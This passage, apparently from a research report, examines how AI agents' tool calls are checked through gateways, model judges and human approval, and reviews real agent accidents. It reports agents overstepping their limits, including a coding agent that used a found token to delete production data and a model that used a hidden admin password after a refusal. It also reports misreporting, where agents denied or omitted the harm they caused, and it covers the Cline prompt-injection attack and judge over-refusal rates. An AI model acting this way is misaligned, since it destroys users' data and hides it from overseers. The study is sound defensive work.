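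A company that uses other people's tools also depends on the developers of those tools. ToFu confirmed flaws in 43% of the public servers it tested. Shi and colleagues studied 53 reported vulnerabilities; maintainers treated 33 of them as a high priority and never responded to three. A tool's own checks offer no protection if its developer is dishonest.

### What MCP requires of servers and orchestrators

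The current MCP specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), also places its strictest requirements on the tool's side. It uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations that developers may depart from with good reason.

| | MCP server | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | must validate all of them | should show them to the user before the call |
| Permission | must control access | should ask the user to confirm sensitive operations |
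| Load | must limit how often callers use a tool | should stop waiting after a set time |
| Results | must clean them | should validate them before the model reads them |
| Records | no stated duty | should log tool use |

Neither column includes a check that the tool suits the task. The user has to notice a wrong tool when the orchestrator asks for confirmation, and the orchestrator's developer has to decide which operations are sensitive enough to need confirmation.

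Annotations could help with that decision. These are optional notes in which a server describes a tool's behaviour, for example that it only reads data. But a dishonest server could label a tool that deletes files as read-only, so orchestrators must treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. Shi and colleagues also found annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools. A developer who wants confirmation for dangerous operations therefore has to keep a separate list of those operations.

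### Fixed rules at a gateway

At a gateway, ordinary code can apply fixed rules to every call, so planted text can't override them. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that checks inside tools are robust but hard to audit when they are scattered across many services. Rules at a gateway are in one place, where a security team can review them. AWS made its version generally available in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

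The AWS gateway refuses every call unless a rule permits it. Developers can write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language for permissions. For the bank's `transfer` tool, a slightly shortened rule could be:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Bank___transfer",
  resource
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("account") &&
  context.input.from_account == principal.getTag("account") &&
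  context.input.amount.lessThanOrEqual(decimal("2000.00"))
};
```

The principal is the logged-in customer, the action is the tool, and `context.input` contains the arguments. The rule permits a transfer only from the customer's own account and only up to $2,000. The customer's account number comes from the login, so the model can't change it.

The $84.50 payment from A-204 passes. The $8,450 payment fails because of its amount, and a payment from the brother's account, A-311, fails because the account doesn't match the login. A call to `list_payees` also fails until someone writes a rule for it. If the bank adds a rule that forbids certain calls, that rule overrides any rule that permits them, whatever order the rules are in.

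The gateway also does part of the selection check. When an orchestrator requests the list of tools, the gateway leaves out any that the rules would always block, so they never reach the model.

Cedar has no loops, so software can analyse its rules mathematically. The analysis can find a rule that never applies, such as one that requires a customer to be both a gold and a platinum member. It can also compare two versions of a rule. In AWS's example, a shop refuses bulk discounts on limited editions, and someone adds the condition that the order must exceed 200 units. This narrows the refusal, so an order for 73 units now gets the discount, even though the extra condition makes the rule look stricter. The analysis shows that the new rule is more permissive. It cannot determine whether $2,000 is a sensible limit.

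Plain Cedar rules check only the current call. AWS has therefore added a compatible language, Dogwood, whose rules can also use earlier events in the same session. In one AWS example, the gateway permits a transfer only to an account whose balance the agent looked up within the past hour. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, such rules can also require an approval before an action or keep a running total under a limit. A running total would stop an agent from getting around the $2,000 limit by splitting $8,450 into five payments in one session.

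### What a gateway can't check

The rule above would allow the mistaken $500 transfer to the landlord because the payment comes from the right account and is under the limit, and the gateway has no record of the customer's question. A Dogwood rule could require confirmation first, but then whoever confirms the transfer has to judge whether it is correct.

A gateway also can't determine how a tool will interpret a string. According to AWS, its rules receive a tool's input parameters as the tool's schema defines them, and the schema contains nothing about the code behind it. Three dangerous arguments from earlier examples show the difficulty:

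- The search text `' OR '1'='1` is harmless if `list_payees` uses bound parameters and dangerous if it doesn't. AWS's *Limitations* explains that Cedar has no regular expressions, only wildcards. A wildcard rule that refused apostrophes would also block O'Brien.
- A rule could refuse file names that contain `..`, but a harmless-looking name may still be a link to another folder.
- A public web address may redirect to a private one, as in the Markdownify case. The redirect happens only after the call has left the gateway.

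The rules also apply only to calls that go through the gateway. A coding agent that can run shell commands may be able to contact a service directly, so the company needs network rules that block direct access. AWS describes Cedar as fast, but its account of the design includes no figures for delay, attacks stopped or legitimate calls refused.

### Asking the model to reconsider its call

The model has the customer's question, so it is better placed than a gateway to notice that the landlord payment is wrong. A defence that works through the model also doesn't require access to a tool's code, which helps when a third party is slow to fix the tool.

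SpellSmith (Shi and colleagues, July 2026) is such a defence. It uses a tool's name, description and schema to estimate which sensitive operations the tool can perform, which parameters could carry a hostile value, and which kinds of flaw could result. It adds this information to the tool's description, along with instructions about what to refuse. The model has to reconsider the user's request, the tool and the arguments before each call runs.

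The researchers tested SpellSmith with GPT-4o on 792 attack prompts for 130 tools with known flaws. They also tried a general warning and deliberately incorrect ones, which described the wrong kind of flaw. The table shows the share of trials in which the attack succeeded:

| Warning in the description | Without reconsidering | With reconsidering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| General warning | 21.63% | 0.67% |
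| Warning about the wrong flaw | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| SpellSmith's warning | 6.69% | 0.04% |

Reconsidering did most of the work. With SpellSmith's warnings as well, only one of the 792 prompts (0.13%) ever succeeded.

The incorrect warnings stopped more attacks than the general warning and nearly as many as SpellSmith's own. The model may therefore have made little use of the warnings' details and just become more likely to refuse any call. That could include legitimate calls, but the researchers didn't measure this. All 792 prompts were attacks, so a model that refused everything would have got the best possible score of 0%.

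They also didn't test an attacker who adapts to the defence. The prompts used ten fixed styles of jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safety training. The only model tested was GPT-4o, from 2024. SpellSmith could be a useful stopgap until a tool is repaired, but these results don't justify leaving the flaw unfixed. Relying only on the agent's own reasoning to control access to tools is a common fault, according to AWS's *Secure agent tool usage*.

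### A second model as judge

If planted text has already misled the agent, asking the same model to reconsider may not help. Some coding agents therefore send each risky call to a separate model, which approves or blocks it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, does this in "auto mode", which is now the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

The judges in Claude Code and Alibaba's Qwen Code work in two stages. The first quickly allows calls that look safe, and the second reasons about the rest. Neither judge reads tool results, which keeps text planted there away from it but also hides information it may need. The judge in OpenAI's Codex does read tool results, in shortened form.

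Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the best evidence for such a judge. The judge blocked 937 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands (89%). After Anthropic improved it, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% in a test with synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research.

Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test with 720 attempts per model, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even without the judge, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so there was almost nothing left for the judge to stop. A judge's effect was clearer in Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's judge. The attackers had tuned their text on an older Claude model and didn't adapt it to these systems.

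Anthropic sells the product, and independent tests have been less favourable. Anthropic reported that, in real use, the product missed 17% of dangerous actions and blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, from April 2026, cites those figures and found a much higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks, partly because some file edits never reached the judge.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, looked for the cause. They ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. In one example, a user asks the agent to remove old experiment files. The benchmark's reference answer permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this limit. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the judge approves.

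The three judges approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope, and blocked between 10% and 37% of permitted ones. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the request nor the tool results contained the rule that the action broke. The researchers then added one sentence with the missing limits to each request and had the judges assess the same actions again:

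| | Out-of-scope actions approved | | Permitted actions blocked | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | Original request | Limits stated | Original request | Limits stated |
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stronger judges didn't solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol approved 82 of Codex's 84 out-of-scope actions, compared with 77 for the weaker model that Codex normally uses. Claude Opus 5.5 approved only one of Claude Code's 24 out-of-scope actions, but it refused to answer at the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, the number wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134.

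These results don't contradict Anthropic's 89%, because Anthropic's commands were dangerous in themselves, whereas deleting old files is wrong only if the files belong to someone else. The benchmark is also more ambiguous than ordinary work, so its miss rates probably overstate how often judges fail in practice.

Some errors remained even with the limits stated. For example, a command to cancel job 4182 doesn't show who owns the job, and a judge that can't read tool results has no way to find out. Codex's judge rates each action for user authorization and for risk. In one run, it rated 30 actions low for authorization and medium for risk, and approved 16 of them, usually because the damage would be small or reversible. A bank would want a low authorization rating to block a payment of any size.

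Stating the limits helped the agents more than the judges. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the extra sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action. But the researchers took these sentences from the reference answers, so the stated limits were always complete and correct. Limits written by users may be less so.

A judge also can't protect a company from its own users. *Ajar* (2026) tested what agent defences leave open and found that auto mode allowed every call the researchers presented as the user's own request. That is reasonable when the user owns the files, but a customer has no authority to approve a call that looks up someone else's balance, so the gateway or the tool has to refuse it.

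### What people catch when they approve calls

The user may know the limits that the judges didn't know, such as whose files the agent may delete. That is a good reason to ask the user before a risky call, but people often approve such requests without much thought.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these prompts probably concern harmless commands, so that figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. The company therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

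The judge blocked 89% of these same commands. The testers caught only six that the judge had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Still, a quarter of real users' interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts.

Part of the problem is that approval prompts can omit what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of damage by agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a user who approves `python3 setup.py` approves whatever is in that script.

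People do better with plain descriptions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day's errands. Of its 18 actions, seven went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or posting publicly that the user was travelling. The participants worked under one of three systems:

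| | Extra actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model decides when to ask | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The person sets rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

In the second system, the model flagged all seven extra actions and three of the eleven that the task required. People then approved 46% of the extra actions. Some of these approvals may have been deliberate. For example, 84% of this group allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which a user might welcome. Only 30% allowed the public post.

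Rules set in advance did worst because most of them deferred the decision. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories, such as spending money, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When prompted, they approved two-thirds of the extra actions. It's unclear why they were more lenient than the other groups.

This result complicates the lesson from Yang and colleagues' study. A precise limit for one task helps both agents and judges, but people who had to set general limits mostly put off deciding. It might work better if the agent proposed limits for a task and asked the user to correct them. Claude Code's users already seem to look at plans more carefully than at single commands, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

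### Fewer and better prompts

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who gets tired and finds that asking the reviewer about more actions can let more harm through. The result comes from a model, not a study of people, but it fits the decline that Anthropic measured over long sessions.

Several vendors therefore reserve human review for riskier actions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks.

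For the $8,450 payment, a prompt that shows only `transfer`, A-204, P-17 and 8450 would be easy to approve by mistake. The bank could instead display this:

> Pay **$8,450.00** to Northern Electric from your current account today? Your last three payments to this company were between $79 and $91. The bank can't reverse this payment.

The second sentence gives information that isn't in the call. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that a person often needs such information to judge an agent's action. The third sentence shows whether the user can undo the action, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests. The same study warns against treating repeated approvals as permission for future actions, because they may reflect fatigue or time pressure.

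Ordinary software should write this prompt from the actual arguments and the bank's records. If the agent wrote it, planted text could make the agent give a harmless-looking summary of a harmful payment. After the customer approves, the orchestrator must run exactly the call that the prompt described.

### Dividing the work

One way to divide responsibility is by the information each party controls. A tool's developer has to make the tool safe whatever arguments it receives. The company that deploys the agent sets permissions and limits at the gateway, and has to test or isolate tools it can't repair. The agent's developer provides the judge and the prompts. AWS recommends a similar arrangement, with strict mode at the model, a schema check in the tool and business rules at the gateway.

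Fixed rules should run first because they take little compute and can refuse some calls before anyone has to consider them. A judge can then assess the remaining risky calls, and the user can decide the few that are still unclear or would do serious damage. The tool should check its arguments every time, even after the user has approved the call.

The table lists the main failures and where each can be caught. Few of the drawbacks have published measurements, and the figures come from different tasks.

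| Failure | Example | Where to catch it | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong type or format | "84 dollars 50" | strict mode, then the tool's schema check | almost no delay |
| Value that changes a query, command or path | `' OR '1'='1` | the tool | no figures for bound parameters or path checks |
| User lacks permission | the brother's balance | the gateway, and again the tool or database | no figures from AWS |
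| Value above a fixed limit | $8,450 | the gateway | no figures from AWS |
| Call comes too early | transfer to an unconfirmed payee | the gateway or orchestrator, using the session's history | no figures from AWS |
| Tool or action doesn't fit the request | the $500 transfer | a judge, then the user | Yang and colleagues: judges blocked 10–37% of permitted actions, or 2–3% with the limits stated |
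| Plausible but wrong value | P-71 instead of P-17 | a comparison with records or the request, then the user | Yan: about 8 seconds per prompt |
| Clearly destructive command | deleting a production database | a judge, plus an isolated environment | *Measuring the Permission Gate* cites 0.4% of harmless actions blocked in real use |

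## Would these checks have prevented the known accidents?

A schema check probably wouldn't have stopped any of the six cases below, because every harmful call seems to have been well formed. A selection or argument check could have refused most of these calls, but in some cases it would have needed information that the call didn't contain.

| Case | Task | Harmful call | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
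| Replit, July 2025 | build an app, with all changes frozen | commands that deleted the production database | wrong target, wrong moment |
| Google Antigravity, November 2025 | clear a project's cache | `rmdir /s /q d:\` | wrong value |
| Cline, February 2026 | sort incoming bug reports | probably a shell command that an attacker planted | injected value, excessive permission |
| Lobstar Wilde, February 2026 | give a stranger about $300 in tokens | a transfer of all the agent's tokens | wrong value |
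| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | delete duplicate cloud resources | `terraform destroy` | wrong target |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | routine work in a test environment | `volumeDelete` on the production data | wrong tool, excessive permission |

Public reports usually describe the damage better than its cause. Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt 96 incidents offline to test the reported causes (*Replication of Agentic Security Events*, 2026). Nearly every incident has a control version meant to lack only the suspected cause. Five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions, compared with at most 1% in the controls.

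### Wrong values: a drive and a wallet

Windows Central reported that a developer asked Antigravity, Google's coding assistant, to clear a cache so that a server could restart. According to the AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D: Drive*, the command that ran was `rmdir`, which deletes a folder, with `/s` to include everything inside it and `/q` to turn off the confirmation question. Deleting a folder is a reasonable way to clear a cache, so the tool was suitable and only the path was wrong.

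An argument check that confined deletions to the project folder would have blocked this call. It would have required the project's location and a way to extract the path from a shell command. The cause of the wrong path is uncertain, since the account comes from the user and Google said only that it was investigating. If other software shortened the path after the model wrote it, a check on the model's original text would have allowed the call.

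Making the deletion reversible would have helped, and doing so requires no knowledge of the task. According to Notebookcheck, the assistant was in a mode that runs commands without asking, and the deleted files bypassed the Recycle Bin. The user recovered little of what was deleted.

Confining an agent to its project folder would not prevent most file damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined the consequences of 207 incidents and exploits, and only 42% involved harm outside the project. In some of the others, agents replaced working source files with placeholders.

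The second wrong value was an amount of money. Nik Pash gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a cryptocurrency wallet and a social media account, and it began sending small gifts to strangers who asked for money. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash describes how a crash wiped the agent's current conversation. The wallet already held about 52 million tokens from a stranger, but the restarted agent no longer had that information. It bought about $300 worth of the same token, checked the balance, treated the whole balance as the new purchase and sent all of it.

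The tool and the recipient were right, and the agent had permission to spend the money. A limit of $1,000 per gift would have blocked the transfer, but the check would have needed the token's price because the call specifies only the number of tokens. A rule against giving away more than the agent had just bought would have needed only the purchase record.

Wang and colleagues describe the mistake differently, as an amount in the wrong unit. In their reconstruction of the accident, none of the five current models repeated the mistake, but the older Llama 3.1 8B did. A limit on the value would have prevented the accident under either explanation.

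No backup can reverse a crypto transfer like this one. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) lists irreversible transactions among the risks of AI-controlled wallets. A separate wallet with a few hundred dollars for gifts would have limited the loss. The recipient sold the tokens for only about $40,000, according to SolanaFloor, so the loss was smaller than the headlines suggested.

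### Targets that the call doesn't name

Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent and had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent still deleted a database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, Replit's chief executive confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data.

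A selection check could have enforced the freeze as a precondition, blocking changes until Lemkin lifted it. The orchestrator would have had to store the freeze as a setting, because the model may ignore or lose an instruction given in the conversation. In 2026, for example, an OpenClaw assistant deleted more than 200 of a user's emails after it summarised a long conversation and lost her instruction to wait for approval. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) suggests recording a user's consent as structured data. It notes that if an agent deletes emails through a shell, a consent rule can flag the unapproved command but not the individual emails.

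Even a stored freeze might not have been enough. In the version that Wang and colleagues built, the agent fixes a bug and then runs `make test` to check its work. The tests recreate a table in a database that development shares with the live site, which destroys the real records. Nothing in the command `make test` would justify blocking it. A check would also need information about what the tests do and which database they use.

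The models destroyed the records in about half the sessions with the shared database, but in none of the 15 sessions where the tests used a temporary one. This is strong evidence for separating the databases, although the real deletion may have happened in another way.

The target was also missing from the call at DataTalks.Club, an online course platform. Its owner, Alexey Grigorev, used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and lists the resources it manages in a state file. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev explains that he had left this file on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began creating duplicates. He asked Claude Code to delete only the duplicates.

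While the agent was working, Grigorev copied the old state file to the new computer. The agent replaced the current file with the old one, which listed the production systems, and then ran `terraform destroy`. The command deleted the database, the network, the servers and the automatic backups.

Asking for confirmation would probably not have helped. The agent had said that it would run `terraform destroy`, and Grigorev let it continue because he thought it would remove only the duplicates. A useful check would have compared the resources Terraform was about to delete with those created that evening. It would have shown that the production database was about to be deleted even though it had not been created that evening.

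Simpler measures would have worked too. Claude had advised Grigorev to keep the new project's infrastructure separate, but he combined the two to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He has since turned on deletion protection, which blocks deletion of the database until someone switches the protection off, though an agent with enough permissions could still do that.

### Permissions that went beyond the task

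PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the accident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent in the editor Cursor ran into a credential problem in the test environment. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to tell the hosting company, Railway, to delete a storage volume. The volume held the production database and its backups.

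The task didn't call for the deletion, so a selection check that compared the action with the request should have refused it. But the agent sent its request through the shell, which coding agents need, so an allowlist of tool names would have let the call through. To stop it, the check would have had to recognise `volumeDelete` inside the command, or the network would have had to block the agent from contacting Railway directly. Cursor advertises guardrails that can stop destructive commands, but it's unclear from Crane's account whether they examined this command.

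Crane had created the token to manage web domains and says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the site didn't make the choice clear. The narrower tokens he lists limit access to one workspace, project or environment, not to one kind of operation. A token for the test environment would have protected the production data, but a token for managing the production site's domains might still have been able to delete its database.

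Railway's dashboard already let users undo a deletion for 48 hours, but the interface that the agent used deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface. The delay would have prevented most of the harm, whatever the agent's reasons were.

The Cline case involved an attacker. Cline, a company that makes a coding assistant, used an agent to sort bug reports, which anyone could submit on GitHub. The security researcher Adnan Khan showed in *Clinejection* (2026) that instructions in a report's title could make the agent run an attacker's code. The attacker could then tamper with files that Cline's nightly release process reused, and steal the credentials for publishing its software.

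On February 17, someone used a stolen credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate program that users hadn't asked for. The altered version contained no malicious code, and Cline replaced it after about eight hours.

A selection check would have been easy to build here, because the agent had only one kind of task. Sorting bug reports requires only reading files and running a few GitHub commands, so Khan recommended taking away the agent's shell and its ability to write files. The check would have needed only the agent's role as input, which no text in a bug report could change. An argument check would have been less reliable, because the package address in Khan's demonstration appeared to belong to Cline's own code repository.

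Khan couldn't confirm that the attacker got in through the sorting agent, though he considered it the most obvious route. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a separate investigation, concluded that the attacker did get in that way. If the attacker used another route, restricting the agent would have made no difference.

Cancelling the stolen credential would have stopped the release in either case. Khan reported the flaw privately on January 1, but Cline removed the agent only after Khan published his findings on February 9. Cline then deleted the wrong credential, so the stolen one still worked eight days later.

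### When backups and narrow credentials matter more

In three of the four deletions, the owners got their data back. According to Vanlightly, the Replit agent told Lemkin that he couldn't undo the deletion, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Amazon restored the DataTalks.Club database after 24 hours from a copy that Grigorev couldn't see. Railway recovered the PocketOS data from its own backups. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, point out that in all three cases the agent's instructions failed and the data was recovered through a layer the agent couldn't reach.

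An accident can do harm even when the data is recovered. PocketOS first had to use a three-month-old backup, so rental companies had no record of bookings for customers who were already at the counter. Backups also can't reverse a payment or make a leaked password secret again.

Kaya and colleagues tested backups and narrow credentials directly. They scripted 22 typical mistakes on four database systems, and each vendor's minimum recommended backup reversed every loss of protected records. Narrow credentials worked less consistently in tests with small open models. They usually prevented agents from deleting whole tables but still allowed them to delete individual records, which many applications have to do. On four of the eight systems tested, narrow credentials hardly changed the loss of original records.

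A narrow credential also helps less if the agent can find a broader one, as the PocketOS agent did. Kaya and colleagues hid an administrator's password in a database table. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, found the password in 70 trials and used it in 20 of them, mostly after the database had refused an earlier command. This is another reason to watch what an agent tries after a refusal.

Wang and colleagues added defences to about half of their rebuilt incidents. For some, they also wrote a variant that does the same harm in a different form, for example by sending account balances as an attachment when the check reads only the message. These are the combined results for the five models:

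| Defence | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions with the variant |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Allowlists, blocklists, narrow credentials and spending limits | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | not tested |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

The second row covers both checks and narrow credentials, so we can't tell from it which works better. Hindsight also lowers the figures in the first column, because the defences came from the incident reports or the vendors' repairs. The 28% is probably a better guide to how such rules handle an accident their authors didn't foresee.

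The simulated user approved only actions that the task called for. Real people approve far more, and the professional testers let through most of the dangerous commands. GPT-5.6-luna completed a smaller share of tasks with confirmation (7 of 27) than without a defence (94 of 234), although the two groups contained different tasks. The other four models completed a larger share with confirmation.

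### The pattern, and what the public record can't show

Five of the six cases involved no attacker. In the larger collection, Wang and colleagues found real-world harm in 72 incidents, of which 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injections. The most common causes were a wrong target (23 incidents) and a drastic action taken without limits or a request for human confirmation (21), and a filter for planted instructions would not have prevented these.

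A check that compares each call with the user's request would also miss some of the accidents. Wang and colleagues went back to the harmful step in 208 sessions and let the model choose again after changing one thing. In 63 of those sessions, removing the task's request for that step, or the pressure to take it, at least halved the harm. The call in those 63 sessions may have matched the request well enough to pass, and the danger came from something the request didn't mention, such as a shared database.

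Warning the models about the danger reduced harm, but not reliably. The researchers added a warning to each tool result, naming the hazard and its consequence. In a set of incidents that the models had often repeated, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions with the warning, while the rates for the other four models ranged up to 62%. With a neutral note of the same length, the rates were 83% to 98%. Someone must also know about the hazard beforehand to write the warning, and that person could often remove the hazard instead.

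Six publicised cases can't show how often agents cause accidents or how many a check would prevent. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) gives the same warning about its 487 records. Nobody knows how many agents were running without incident, and there are no matching systems with and without a given check to compare. Accidents that a check prevents also rarely become news. If the bank's software refuses the $8,450 payment, the customer simply corrects the amount.

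The reports that do appear may be wrong. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, October 2026) covered the loss of a Swedish reality show's final cut. Wang and colleagues report that the broadcaster's own investigation blamed human error. They also had to correct details in 76 of the 253 incident records they collected.

An agent's own explanation is weak evidence too. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, but a model can give a plausible explanation without an accurate record of why it acted. In the rebuilt incidents, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message left out or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.
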